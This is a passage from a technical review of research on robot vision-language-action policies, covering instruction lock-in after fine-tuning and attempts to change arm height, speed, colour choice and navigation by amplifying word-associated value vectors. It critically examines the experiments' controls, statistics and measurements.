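The 64% for π0.5 can't be compared directly with the 97% that Swann and colleagues found for it on LIBERO, because Mai and colleagues used activations from the last or nearly last layer, their own labels, and a classifier that gives each class equal weight in training. The share of memorised features seems to have little to do with the success rate. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of LIBERO rollouts and X-VLA in 95.8%, even though almost all of X-VLA's image features were memorised. Mai and colleagues describe their evidence linking features to behaviour as associative, since they didn't intervene on the features.

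### Lock-in

After fine-tuning, a policy can retain a concept but stop following instructions that name it. Huang, Shao and colleagues (*Breaking Lock-In*, 2026) examine policies that stop responding to new instructions after fine-tuning on a small dataset. They call this lock-in when the policy keeps repeating the trained behaviour even though it has learned the skill and saw the relevant concepts in pretraining.

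Lock-in takes two forms. In concept lock-in, a policy fine-tuned only on picking up bread still picks up the bread when told to pick up the apple. In spatial lock-in, a policy fine-tuned only on reaching for the right-hand cup still reaches for it when told to reach for the left one.

This can happen with narrow data because the policy can fit them without using the instruction, as with the penguin data. Many VLAs may already rely heavily on camera images. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang ran more than 25,000 rollouts across π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and the much smaller ACT, and found that vision dominates when these policies combine their inputs.

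Huang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the visual encoder. A common way of fine-tuning with LoRA limits how much the language backbone and action expert can change but lets the visual encoder change freely. The backbone might then still represent "apple" but be unable to match the word to the object, because the image features it receives have changed. In one test, they trained a policy to stack a blue block on a green one and then asked for the reverse. With standard fine-tuning, the attention from the instruction to the image stayed on the blue block. This example covers only one task, and attention maps don't establish what causes an action.

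The penguin policy may have had the same weakness. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST with the default LoRA settings of openpi, the published code for the π models. According to Huang and colleagues, that code leaves the visual encoder fully trainable. If this also held for π0-FAST at the time, the encoder could have drifted during the 5,000 steps of training on one instruction.

### Restoring the effect of an instruction

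The remedy, DeLock, has one part for training and one for use. During training, it adds a penalty for moving the visual encoder's weights θ_v away from their pretrained values:

L = L_BC + λ‖θ_v − θ_v^pre‖²,

where L_BC is the ordinary imitation loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

When the policy runs, DeLock uses contrastive prompt guidance. At each step of turning noise into an action chunk, the policy computes one direction v₋ under the instruction from training and another, v₊, under the new instruction. It then follows

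v = v₋ + w(v₊ − v₋).

With w = 1, this is the policy's response to the new instruction. A larger w exaggerates the difference between the two responses. Suppose that, in one dimension, positive values move the arm right and negative values move it left. The trained instruction gives 1.0, and the new one, which asks for the left cup, gives 0.8. The new instruction has some effect, but the arm still goes right. With w = 6, the result is 1.0 + 6 × (−0.2) = −0.2, and the arm goes left. If both instructions gave 1.0, no value of w would change the result.

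Huang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 separately on eight tasks, four in simulation with 100 demonstrations each and four on a real arm with 80 each. Seven of the tasks tested new instructions, in 20 trials each. The table combines the results for three tasks with new objects or colours, three with new locations, and one with both, which was opening a door with a different label. RETAIN, the main rival method, averages the weights of the fine-tuned and pretrained policies.

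| Policy | New object or colour | New location | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLock | 55 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 13 of 20 |
| DeLock without prompt guidance | 50 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| DeLock without the drift penalty | 18 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| DeLock with a frozen visual encoder | 43 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 4 of 20 |
| RETAIN | 9 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 1 of 20 |

For new objects and colours, limiting the encoder's drift produced most of the improvement. For new locations, the policy needed both parts. Freezing the encoder completely did worse than penalising its drift, so some visual adaptation seems to help.

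The main comparison doesn't include plain fine-tuning. The version without the drift penalty comes closest, but it apparently still used prompt guidance. RETAIN trained every weight while DeLock used LoRA on the backbone, which may account for some of the gap between them. With 20 trials per task, small differences on any one task mean little, but the increase from 0 to 38 successes out of 60 is far too large to be chance.

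More data did not fully solve the problem either. A π0.5 fine-tuned on all of DROID succeeded in 36 of 40 trials on the two real tasks with new objects or colours. When asked for the left cup, it succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, and Huang and colleagues say it seemed to switch between the cups at random. It never opened the correct labelled door.

DeLock is also limited in practice because an operator must know both the trained instruction and the new one in advance, and the policy must compute two directions at every step.

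### Readable concepts and unresponsive instructions

The findings on value vectors and on lock-in can both be true of the same policy. Häon and colleagues examined the language backbone, while concept lock-in seems to come largely from the visual encoder, which their token counts don't cover. Protecting the encoder restored most responses to new objects and colours without any special treatment of the backbone. This suggests that the backbone had kept the relevant words but the policy could no longer match them to what the cameras showed.

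Spatial lock-in is different. Even with the encoder protected, the policies failed all 60 trials with new locations until Huang and colleagues amplified the difference between instructions. That difference must still have contained useful information about "left" and "right", but its effect was too weak to redirect the arm. This is the best evidence so far that activation steering could succeed where an instruction fails.

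The difference between two instructions already reflects how their words affect the action, because the policy produces it in response to the complete instructions. Researchers instead choose a value vector by its list of words, so amplifying it may have little effect on the arm or the wrong effect. In the DROID comparison, fine-tuning changed the action tokens in the value vectors far more than the words, so a vector could keep "low" at the top of its list while its effect on movement changed.

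"Low" is also a harder case than "apple" or "left". Robot pretraining gives a policy many chances to learn which object or side an instruction refers to, but it may contain few instructions about how high to carry something. If π0-FAST never learned to connect "low" with carrying objects low, there was no connection for fine-tuning to preserve.

Fine-tuning could still have connected "low" to the arm's movements without labels. The cameras show the arm staying near the table in the low recordings, and a network trained on captioned images might represent that as "low". If so, the "low" value vectors would be active during low carries, and fine-tuning could link them to the movements that follow. We could test this by running the trained policy's network on the low and high recordings and comparing the coefficients of those vectors. If the coefficients were no larger in the low recordings,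 any effect of steering with the vectors would probably come from a connection made in pretraining or from disturbing the network.

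## The experiment on unlabelled height and speed

Häon and colleagues set the coefficients by hand, rather than reading them, and measured how the arm's movements changed. They did this for two tasks on a real robot and for a different VLA in simulation, and presented the results at the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025. In the real-robot experiments, they deliberately left height and speed out of the instructions to test whether steering with a general concept such as "low" could make the policy reproduce a particular behaviour from its recordings.

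### The recordings and the training

The robot was a UR5, a six-joint arm, fitted with a gripper and a wrist camera. A fixed camera overlooked the table. π0-FAST's training data did not include this setup, and the model could not reasonably do the tasks without fine-tuning. To record demonstrations, an operator moved the gripper with a joystick while the system saved images, joint positions and commands ten times a second. The toys and the arm started in nearly the same places each time, so their positions were less likely to have indicated the style, though the paper doesn't specify whether the operator recorded the styles in separate blocks or mixed them.

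The first task is the penguin task, with 25 recordings at each height. In the second, the arm puts a toy seal on a blue or a white plate. There are 120 recordings of this task, 20 for each combination of plate and speed (slow, medium or fast). The instruction is "place seal on blue plate" or "place seal on white plate". All three speeds are equally common with both instructions, so the instruction gives no information about speed. If both plates were on the table, the seal policy had to use the instruction to choose the plate, whereas the penguin policy could do its task without using its instruction.

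The policy's input consists of the two current camera images, the six joint positions and the gripper position. The images and joint positions show when the arm is raised, so a high carry tends to stay high. Input from a single moment doesn't show speed, apart from any motion blur, so the policy can't detect that it is in the middle of a slow movement and could pick a new speed with every action chunk.

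Slow recordings also last longer, so they contribute more training examples. If the fast, medium and slow recordings lasted 5, 10 and 15 seconds (invented durations), half of the examples would be slow and a sixth would be fast, even though each speed has 40 recordings.

Häon and colleagues fine-tuned a separate LoRA model for each task, for 5,000 steps with 32 examples per step, or 160,000 examples in total. If a penguin recording lasted about 10 seconds, the dataset would contain 7,500 moments, and training would use each one about 21 times. With this much repetition, a policy could learn small details of individual recordings.

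Both policies predict chunks of ten actions, and each chunk covers one second of movement at the recording rate. Each action is a set of joint and gripper positions, so none of the output numbers is a height. To carry the toy lower, the policy has to change several joint angles together.

### Choosing six vectors by keyword

Häon and colleagues steered with value vectors because doing so requires no extra robot data. They acknowledge that a sparse autoencoder might be better at separating concepts spread over several neurons, but training one takes a lot of data.

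For each intervention, the researchers looked at the ten tokens that each value vector promotes most. They then picked the six vectors whose top ten tokens contained their chosen keywords most often.

| Set | Keywords | Some other tokens in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "low" | "high" in two vectors, one of which also has "medium"; programming terms such as "PerformLayout" |
| High | "high" | "low" in one vector; "middle" in another; Turkish and Dutch words for "high" |
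| Slow | "slow", "safe" | "calm", "tempo"; four action tokens in one vector |
| Fast | "fast", "risk" | "quickly"; the Italian "veloce"; two action tokens in one vector |

Much of each list is different spellings of one word, such as "low", "Low" and "LOW". The selection therefore favours vectors that promote many forms of the keyword, and these may not be the ones that most affect movement. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, also note that this method selects neurons by concept word rather than by the behaviour they produce.

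Some of the vectors are also poor matches for the intended concept. The two "low" vectors that also promote "high" might represent levels in general, in which case amplifying them would not favour a low carry. Three of the six "slow" vectors are listed with forms of "safe" and no form of "slow". If amplifying the set slows the arm, the cause could be a link between safety and gentle movement rather than the concept of slowness. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers always amplified all six vectors together.

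The "slow" vector with four action tokens in its top ten might change the movement directly. None of the "low" vectors has any in its top ten, so their effect on the arm more likely depends on how later layers process them.

### Fixing the coefficients at 10

During steering, the coefficient of each chosen vector is 10. For a set S of chosen vectors, the feed-forward output becomes

FFN_steered(x) = Σ_{i∈S} 10vᵢ + Σ_{i∉S} mᵢvᵢ.

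The formula does not depend on the stage of the task, so the "low" vectors stay at 10 while the arm reaches for the penguin, grips it, carries it and lets go, although the operator only wants to change how the arm carries it. This constant steering could interfere with the grasp even if it improved the carry.

The sign of the push is less obvious than the word lists suggest. In these models, each coefficient is a product,

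mᵢ = GELU(aᵢ) · bᵢ,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are two weighted sums of the layer's input. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative numbers to nearly zero. Because bᵢ can be negative, the network can also use a vector in reverse, so that a "low" vector makes "low" less likely. Setting its coefficient to 10 assumes that the positive direction is the one that lowers the arm.

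Häon and colleagues also tried fixing only the first factor in OpenVLA, which makes the coefficient GELU(α) · bᵢ, so the network still determines the sign. They report that this performed similarly in exploratory tests, but give no figures. If bᵢ often changed sign, the two versions should behave differently. Either it rarely does for these vectors, or the effect depends less on the direction of the push than the word lists imply.

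### Baselines and measurements

Each task had three kinds of baseline. One was the unsteered policy given the instruction from training, which for the seal task was always the blue-plate instruction.

Another condition changed the instruction and used no steering. The researchers put the keywords in front of the original instruction, which gave "low place penguin in basket" and "slow safe place seal on blue plate", with matching versions for high and fast. This wording is odd, and an ordinary request such as "carry the penguin low" might have worked better because it would be closer to the model's pretraining text.

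In the last baseline, the random-vector control, the researchers fixed six randomly chosen value vectors at 10 and used the same six for the whole evaluation. They don't report how long these vectors were or which layers they came from.

For the penguin task, the arm did ten rollouts per condition, and the researchers recorded the hand's maximum height above the robot's base in each rollout. This measurement doesn't distinguish a low carry from a failed one, because the maximum height would also be low if the arm never lifted the penguin properly.

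They measured speed differently. At each moment, they ran every version of the policy on the same observation but sent only the unsteered policy's action to the arm. For each version, they calculated the average distance between successive hand positions in its predicted actions, again over ten rollouts. Because all the versions saw the same images, differences in where the arm was can't explain differences in speed.

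But this also means the steered policy never controlled the arm in the speed test. Suppose the "slow" vectors would have made the arm stop just above the seal. In the test, the unsteered policy would have kept the arm moving, and the steered policy would have received the next image as usual. Its small predicted movements would have counted as slow. Häon and colleagues say in their limitations that a cluster of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and their speed test is not well suited to telling these apart.

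### Results on the robot

Amplifying the "low" vectors gave the lowest carries of any condition, and amplifying the "slow" vectors gave the smallest predicted movements. The "high", "fast" and random vectors made little difference to the policy's behaviour. Adding keywords to the instruction had less effect than steering in both tasks.

The paper presents these results as box plots, without a table of averages or a significance test. Each task had six conditions, counting the two changed instructions separately. If none of them had a real effect, the "low" condition would still come out lowest one time in six, and the predicted condition would come out lowest in both tasks one time in 36. The rankings alone are therefore moderate evidence. The researchers describe the shifts as clear, which would make chance a less likely explanation, but how much less likely depends on how large the shifts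 are compared with the variation between rollouts.

On the project's web page, Häon and colleagues describe the results more favourably, saying that the "high" vectors make the robot work in a higher space and the "fast" vectors make it faster. This is true compared with the "low" and "slow" vectors. But the paper reports little difference from the unsteered policy, which is the comparison that matters to an operator who wants the arm to go higher or faster than it already does.

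Tcheng and Zhu also note that the paper does not report task success. An appendix provides some indirect evidence for the penguin task. It plots the hand's height in ten rollouts with the "low" vectors and ten with the "high" vectors, from when the arm picks up the penguin to when it releases it into the basket. This suggests that steering did not usually prevent the arm from finishing. However, the paper doesn't report whether any rollouts failed and had to be repeated, and it has no such plot for the other conditions. Task success matters here because *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which builds on this way of choosing neurons, found that steering at a fixed strength involves a trade-off with it.

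The comparison with prompting is also limited, because it covers only one wording and one steering strength. Stronger steering would probably have changed the movement more and, past some point, made the policy worse at the task. Still, these keywords had little effect even on a policy that needed its instruction to choose the plate. The seal policy may have kept using the colour words without connecting "slow" to its movements.

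### Why only "low" and "slow" had an effect

Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its unsteered movement as high and fast. Amplifying "high" would then change little.

For height, this fits the earlier example with carries at 10, 20 and 30 cm, if the one-second chunks are too short to cover the whole lift. A policy that always takes the most probable action would then never carry low, because two thirds of the recordings keep rising at 10 cm. Steering could produce a low carry by slightly more than doubling the odds of turning towards the basket at that point. If the unsteered arm already went up to 30 cm, the recordings would contain no higher carry for the "high" vectors to select.

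We could check this by comparing the unsteered arm's height with the recorded heights, but the paper describes those only as low, medium and high. Without measurements, we can't tell whether the unsteered carry was high, or whether the steered carry matched the 25 low recordings.

The explanation works less well for speed. Slow recordings contribute more training examples, so we would expect an unsteered policy to lean towards slow movement. It might still move fast for some other reason.

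Disturbing the network might also make the arm lift less and move more slowly, whatever the vectors mean. The random-vector control is evidence against this, though it used only one set of vectors. The "high" and "fast" sets also consisted of six vectors fixed at 10, and they did not noticeably lower or slow the arm. A general disturbance from six amplified vectors therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

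But the sets may also differ in which layers their vectors come from. Each value vector has an index number, and in OpenVLA these numbers run from the first layer to the last. If π0-FAST uses the same order, the "low" set includes one vector from very early in the network (number 5,674) and the "slow" set includes two fairly early ones (73,159 and 104,785), while all the "high" and "fast" vectors come later (239,787 upwards). A change in an early layer passes through more of the network, so it could have a different effect regardless of the word the vector is associated with. The random set had little effect, though, and six vectors drawn at random from the whole network would probably include some early ones.

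Fine-tuning could also have weakened the "high" and "fast" vectors. Häon and colleagues warn that training on such a small dataset may make a policy harder to steer. If they are right, steering may work better in a policy with broader training than it did here.

The largest gap in the evidence is that the experiment did not include a policy trained without the variation. If the "low" vectors lowered the carry just as much in a policy fine-tuned on 75 medium carries, the effect would not depend on the low recordings. The paper calls its method zero-shot because choosing the vectors takes no further training or robot trials. But the penguin policy had already trained on 25 low carries, and the experiment doesn't establish whether steering depended on them.

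### Fast and slow in simulation

The simulation experiments used an OpenVLA already fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long tasks. Häon and colleagues picked sets of 10 or 20 "fast" and "slow" vectors by hand and set their coefficients to 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 20, which gave 12 fast-slow pairs of settings. They ran each setting ten times on each task, for about 2,400 rollouts in all. They fixed the random seeds to compare matching rollouts.

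On average, the hand moved 27.73% further with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones, and the largest difference was 148.54%. Unlike the robot experiments, this comparison includes no results for the unsteered policy or for random vectors, so the average difference could come entirely from the "slow" vectors. For example, the difference would be about 28% if the hand moved 100 units both without steering and with the "fast" vectors, but only 78 units with the "slow" ones. This would match the robot results, where only "slow" had a clear effect.

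The statistics are also hard to interpret. The paper reports 10 matched comparisons rather than 12 and doesn't explain the difference. It describes all 10 as significant at p < 0.001, with effect sizes d from −0.091 to 1.419. The negative value presumably means that in at least one setting the hand moved less with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones, which contradicts the paper's claim that the "fast" vectors consistently produced larger movements.

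An effect of 0.091 is also too small to reach that level of significance with 100 pairs of rollouts. In a paired test where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences,

t = d√n.

With d = 0.091 and n = 100, t is 0.91, but p < 0.001 requires about 3.4. Reaching that threshold would take about 1,300 pairs. The researchers may have counted timesteps as separate observations, but neighbouring timesteps in a rollout are far from independent, so the p-values would be much too small. They could also have calculated d from the spread of the rollouts rather than the spread of the paired differences, but then 100 pairs would be enough only if matching rollouts were almost perfectly correlated. The larger effects don't have this problem, since an effect of 1.419 would be significant with far fewer than 100 rollouts.

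Nobody deliberately varied the speed in LIBERO's demonstrations, and Datres and colleagues found almost no distinct alternatives in them. If "fast" and "slow" vectors can still change how far the hand moves, steering does not seem to need a set of contrasting demonstrations. The change on the UR5 in the penguin experiment might then have happened without the low and slow recordings too. However, human demonstrators vary somewhat in speed, so the LIBERO policy may still have been trained on some variation in speed.

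### Early and late layers

The other simulation experiment tested where in the network steering works best, using vectors for "up". To find these vectors, the researchers grouped the network's value vectors automatically. For each one, they took its top five tokens and averaged their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens in the model), giving more weight to the tokens it promoted most. They then grouped vectors with similar averages and chose the group closest to the word "up". They did this separately for the first half of the network's 352,255 value vectors, the second half, and all of them together.

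Häon and colleagues tried three group sizes and six strengths for vectors from the early layers, the late layers and the whole network, making 54 settings. Together with the 24 "fast" and "slow" settings, these account for the 78 ablations mentioned on the project page. The average displacement along the Y axis was 0.007 for early vectors, 0.086 for late vectors and 0.098 for vectors from the whole network. The last two barely differed (effect size −0.062). The researchers consider this consistent with explicit ideas about motion being concentrated in the final layers.

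The late and whole-network groups unsurprisingly gave very similar results. Of the ten "up" vectors the paper lists as chosen from the whole network, nine have numbers in the second half, so at that group size the two conditions largely tested vectors from the same part of the network. Late vectors are also closer to the output and can affect the action tokens more directly. The researchers chose the early group separately, so it may have been a poorer match for "up". The experiment therefore shows that these late vectors were more effective, but not that the network keeps its concepts of motion in its later layers.

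The paper doesn't define the Y axis. Tcheng and Zhu, working with another set of LIBERO tasks, use z for height and x and y for horizontal position. If Häon and colleagues used the same coordinates, they measured how far the "up" vectors moved the hand sideways.

This could plausibly happen because OpenVLA uses the same 256 tokens for all seven numbers in an action. The one early vector on the list promotes both "up" and the action token for 0.428. That token means upward movement only when the network is producing the number for height. At other positions it stands for sideways movement, rotation or something else. Fixing such a vector's coefficient throughout the sequence could therefore push several of these numbers towards 0.428 at once.

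## Steering by words on other robots and tasks

Several groups have since chosen neurons by their associated words and amplified them in other policies. None of them repeated the penguin experiment, because none fine-tuned a policy on demonstrations that deliberately differed in a way the instructions left out. Nobody varied the demonstrations on purpose in the simulated tests of height and speed, and the instructions named the difference in the tests of colour and navigation. These experiments can still show whether amplifying a word's value vectors moves a robot in the expected way.

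### Carrying objects higher in simulation

Tcheng and Zhu tried to make a version of OpenVLA-OFT carry objects higher in LIBERO's Goal suite. This version outputs action tokens instead of continuous numbers. It had trained on all 130 LIBERO tasks, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded task success. They selected 20 neurons with the keyword "up" and fixed the neurons' coefficients at 10 or 20 throughout each rollout. For comparison, they put the word "high" in front of the instruction without changing the activations.

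Their measure of carry height, h_carry, is the hand's average height while it carries an object. Moments when the hand moves further sideways count for more, so hovering in one place doesn't raise the average. They convert it to a style score,

style = (h_carry − h_base) / σ,

where h_base is the unsteered policy's median on the same task and σ is the gap between its 5th and 95th percentiles. On the two tasks in the main comparison, putting a bowl on a cabinet and on a plate, σ is about 22 mm.

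| Condition | Style score, cabinet and plate | Success, cabinet and plate | Success, other eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.00 | 99% | 96% |
| "high" added to the instruction | +0.09 | 100% | 96% |
| "up" neurons at 10 | −0.31 | 88% | 63% |
| "up" neurons at 20 | no score | 0% | 2% |

At strength 10, the "up" neurons lowered the carry by about 7 mm, while the added word raised it by about 2 mm. On a third bowl task, the same neurons raised the carry by about 3 mm. They had no consistent effect on height, though steering them this strongly ruined many rollouts on other tasks. With 50 rollouts per task, the fall from 96% to 63% is too large to be chance. But Tcheng and Zhu didn't test randomly chosen neurons, so we can't tell whether the damage came from the meaning of "up" or from the size of the disturbance.

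The arm could carry the bowl higher, since small trained adapters raised the carry by more than 100 mm on the same two tasks. But the unsteered policy's carries varied little in height, with nine in ten successful ones falling within a band of about 22 mm. Reinforcement learning may have removed some of the variety in the original demonstrations. If steering the "up" neurons had raised the carry by 100 mm, the movement would probably have been new rather than recovered from the training data.

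### Adjusting the strength during a rollout

Instead of fixing the coefficient, CTRL-STEER, the method in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measures the arm's height or speed during the rollout and adjusts the coefficient in response. Its simpler version uses a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering, which sets

α_t = K_P e_t + K_I Σ e_τ + K_D (e_t − e_{t−1}).

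Here e_t is the gap between the target and the current value. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to gaps that persist, and the third to how quickly the gap is changing. The target was either twice the hand's starting height or a speed of 30 cm/s. The coefficient had to stay between 0 and 20, so the controller could weaken the steering but not reverse it.

The other version uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that sets a separate coefficient for each neuron. Each task requires its own network, and the reward combines height or speed with task success.

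Both versions steer ten neurons. The researchers found them by searching all layers for value vectors related to "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", then removing by hand those with unrelated or conflicting meanings. Most of the candidates were in the second half of the network. The paper lists the same six words for height and speed, but the two fixed-strength tests presumably used different neurons, because a strength of 20 gave 41% success on the Goal suite for height and 2.5% for speed.

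The main experiments used OpenVLA policies fine-tuned separately on four LIBERO suites, with 20 rollouts per task. The success rates below are averages over the suites.

| Strength | Height test | Speed test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Trained controller | 73.9% | 76.1% |

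The controllers avoided the damage but barely changed the movement. No method raised the hand's average height by more than 6 mm in any suite, and a fixed strength of 20 lowered it in all four. The trained controller changed average speed by between −0.2 and +0.1 cm/s, from unsteered speeds of 11 to 18 cm/s. Its higher success rates may simply come from being trained on each task with a reward for success.

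The paper relies partly on another measure, which adds up the hand's height above a threshold over the whole rollout. A long rollout can score well on this measure even if the arm is lower than usual. This seems to have happened with X-VLA, the other policy in the paper. At a fixed strength of 20, its score rose from 162 to 627, while its average height fell from 1.041 to 1.020 m and its success rate from 59% to 25%. An arm that got stuck above the threshold would produce these numbers.

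The clearest positive result comes from simulated pick-and-place tasks based on BridgeData V2, a large set of real robot recordings. The PID controller increased OpenVLA's average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s and its success rate from 40% to 46%. The trained controller increased them to 21.4 cm/s and 49%. Steering at a fixed strength of 20 gave 25.2 cm/s but only 15% success. The paper gives no measure of spread for these figures.

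This result also doesn't show that the words mattered. Reinforcement learning with a reward for speed might find useful coefficients for almost any ten neurons. The PID controller doesn't learn, so its smaller improvement is better evidence that the choice of neurons mattered, but the paper doesn't compare the chosen neurons with random ones.

### Red and yellow chips on a real arm

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested value vectors on a physical robot, with a random-vector control. They used a π0.5 policy fine-tuned with LoRA to move one arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot towards a cluster of coloured chips. The usual instructions were "Approach the red chips" and "Approach the yellow chips", which presumably also accompanied the training demonstrations. The positions of the two clusters varied, so the policy had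 to find the right colour rather than repeat one movement.

For the steering test, they changed the instruction to "Approach the chips" and amplified six value vectors for one colour at strength 10. They found the red vectors with the words "red", "crimson", "scarlet" and "reddish", and used a similar list for yellow. Two other conditions named a colour in the instruction and left the activations unchanged. Each condition had ten rollouts, scored by

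Δd = d_yellow − d_red,

where each d is the closest the hand came to that cluster. A positive score means that it got closer to red.

Naming the colour in the instruction affected the arm's choice more clearly than steering did. The scores with the colour vectors varied more and overlapped those from six random vectors at the same strength. Jin and colleagues found no consistent movement towards the amplified colour, though ten rollouts could be too few to detect a modest preference.

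On the UR5, by contrast, steering had more effect than prompting. Prompting worked better on the chip policy, which is unsurprising because that policy had probably learned from instructions that named the colours. Even with the neutral instruction, colour is not a latent behaviour in the sense used here, because the operator could still get either colour by naming it.

### Left, right and forward in navigation

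Navigation policies follow written directions through a building using camera images. Makowski, Gode and colleagues studied one called DualVLN in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026). In DualVLN, a VLM passes information to a diffusion model that generates the movement. The VLM learned in training to output arrow symbols instead of words for directions, but it still output the word "stop".

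They compared DualVLN's value vectors with those of Qwen2.5-VL, the VLM it was fine-tuned from. For each layer, they counted the vectors that had "forward", "left", "right", "stop" or an arrow among their top 20 tokens. The direction words were still present after fine-tuning, and the arrows had become more common, particularly in the last layers. Words can therefore remain in the value vectors after a model stops producing them, as Häon and colleagues found in manipulation policies.

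Makowski and colleagues tested whether these vectors still affected movement by fixing the coefficients for one concept at 10 and, according to their formula, those for the opposite concept at −10. They ran two such tests over five episodes.

| Amplified | Suppressed | Forward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "forward" | "turn" | +3.2% | −19.3% | −0.8% |
| "left" | "right" | +0.8% | +7.8% | −3.0% |

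The changes go in the expected directions, but suppressing "turn" affected left turns far more than right turns. The percentages in each row don't add up to zero, so they are probably relative to how often the policy made each movement before steering. If left turns were rare in the five episodes, a change of 19% could amount to only a few turns. This test had no random-vector control, and the paper reports neither the spread nor the success rates for the steered episodes.

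Navigation instructions also constantly specify which way to turn, so training on them should link these words to movement much more strongly than the penguin recordings link "low" to movement. When the researchers deleted words from the instructions, DualVLN's predicted path changed in about four-fifths of cases.

Another experiment in the same study did use random vectors as a comparison, but its steering direction was computed from recorded activations instead of chosen by its words. The policy, AwareVLN, sometimes writes out its reasoning before it moves. It did so in 12% of its decisions with its usual camera but only 3% with a lower, fisheye camera. The researchers took its average activations when it reasoned, subtracted the average when it moved directly, and added the difference at one layer as the policy produced its first token. Across 306 decisions, this raised the reasoning rate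 to 20% at strength 0.5 and 100% at strength 4. Random vectors never raised it above 3%.

On a real robot, an operator turned this steering on only after the policy had made a wrong choice or become stuck. The overall success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. These percentages are consistent with 43 trials in which the policy succeeded 16 times unaided and recovered from 16 of its 27 failures. The policy might have recovered from some of those failures without steering if it had continued or tried again, but the study did not test this. The control in simulation is good evidence that the direction triggers reasoning. But this reasoning is text, so the method is closer to steering an ordinary language model than to changing how an arm moves.

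### Possible reasons for the mixed results

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Test | Policy | Difference in the training data | Words amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues, real arm | π0-FAST, action tokens | Height or speed, deliberate and unlabelled | "low", "high", "slow", "fast" |
| Tcheng and Zhu | OpenVLA-OFT, action tokens | No deliberate difference in height | "up" |
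| CTRL-STEER on LIBERO | OpenVLA, action tokens | No deliberate difference in height or speed | Six direction words |
| Jin and colleagues | π0.5, action expert | Colour, named in the instructions | "red", "yellow" and similar words |
| Makowski and colleagues | DualVLN, diffusion model | Direction, named in the instructions | "forward", "left" |

The results for height and speed conflict less than they seem to, because the later tests all steered towards higher or faster movement, which had little effect on the UR5 either. None of them amplified "low" or "slow", so they don't contradict the original result for those words.

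Strength probably explains some of the lost success. The same coefficient can push different models by different amounts, because value vectors differ in length and in their usual coefficients. The number of vectors also matters. If n vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, fixing all their coefficients at α adds a push of α√n times that length, ignoring their usual coefficients. With α = 10, the push is about 24 times the length of one vector for the six vectors on the UR5, and about 45 times for the 20 in OpenVLA-OFT. If the vectors all pointed the same way, the figures would be 60 and 200. But a weaker push might not have helped. In the CTRL-STEER height test, fixed strengths of 5 and 10 left success about the same and didn't raise the arm noticeably.

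The architecture could explain the failure on colour. π0.5's action expert reads information, called keys and values, that each backbone layer computes from its input. A change to one layer's feed-forward output can therefore reach the action expert only through later layers. A change in the first of the 18 layers can affect what the other 17 pass on, but a change in the last has no effect. Jin and colleagues saw this pattern when they switched off 16 random features at once. Success on the Goal suite fell to 8% when the features were in the first layer, but was still 96% when they were in the second-last. Choosing vectors by their words may tend to select late layers, as it did in OpenVLA. If the red and yellow vectors were also in late layers, they had little chance to affect the arm. The words in an instruction enter before the first layer, so they can affect what every layer passes on.

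Architecture can't fully explain which policies respond to steering, though. Tcheng and Zhu's policy outputs its actions as tokens and still didn't respond as intended. DualVLN has a separate diffusion model and did seem to respond, but that result comes from only five episodes.

A word can also name the right kind of movement but the wrong direction. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an example from π0.5 in LIBERO, using individual features rather than value vectors. Holding the feature labelled +x at a fixed value made movement along +x less common, while holding one labelled −x made every step go along +x. A similar reversal could explain why the "up" neurons made the robot carry objects slightly lower on two tasks, although a 7 mm change could also be a side effect of disturbing the activations.

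The right steering direction may also depend on what the robot is doing. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that the same change to an action can have different physical effects in different states, so in their theory the steering direction generally varies with the state. The value-vector method adds the same vectors throughout, so an upward push might help while the arm carries a bowl but stop it from reaching down to grasp the bowl.

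Steering by colour poses a further difficulty because the policy has to locate the red chips before it can approach them, whereas it can carry something lower just by changing its path. Amplifying "red" does not provide the chips' location. If steering makes the network represent both clusters as redder, it does not direct the arm towards one rather than the other.

The breadth of the training data may also affect how easily a policy can be steered. The CTRL-STEER controllers changed speed more on the BridgeData tasks than they did with policies fine-tuned on single LIBERO suites. This fits Häon and colleagues' warning that narrow fine-tuning could make a policy harder to steer, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

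Steering may have worked on the UR5 because the low and slow movements were in its training data. That experiment was also the only one here to use π0-FAST and the only one to amplify "low" and "slow". Any of these differences could explain the result, and the later tests don't separate them.

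## Directions fitted to behaviour

Choosing a value vector by its words assumes that the words predict what the vector does to the arm, and in several policies they did not. Researchers can start from the movement instead. They collect examples of a behaviour, record the activations that go with it, and compute a direction from the two. For the penguin policy, the simplest version would be

v = mean(h | low carry) − mean(h | high carry),

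where each average covers one layer's activations while the network processes the recordings of that style. The word "low" plays no part in this, so the method could work even if fine-tuning had cut the word's connection to the arm.

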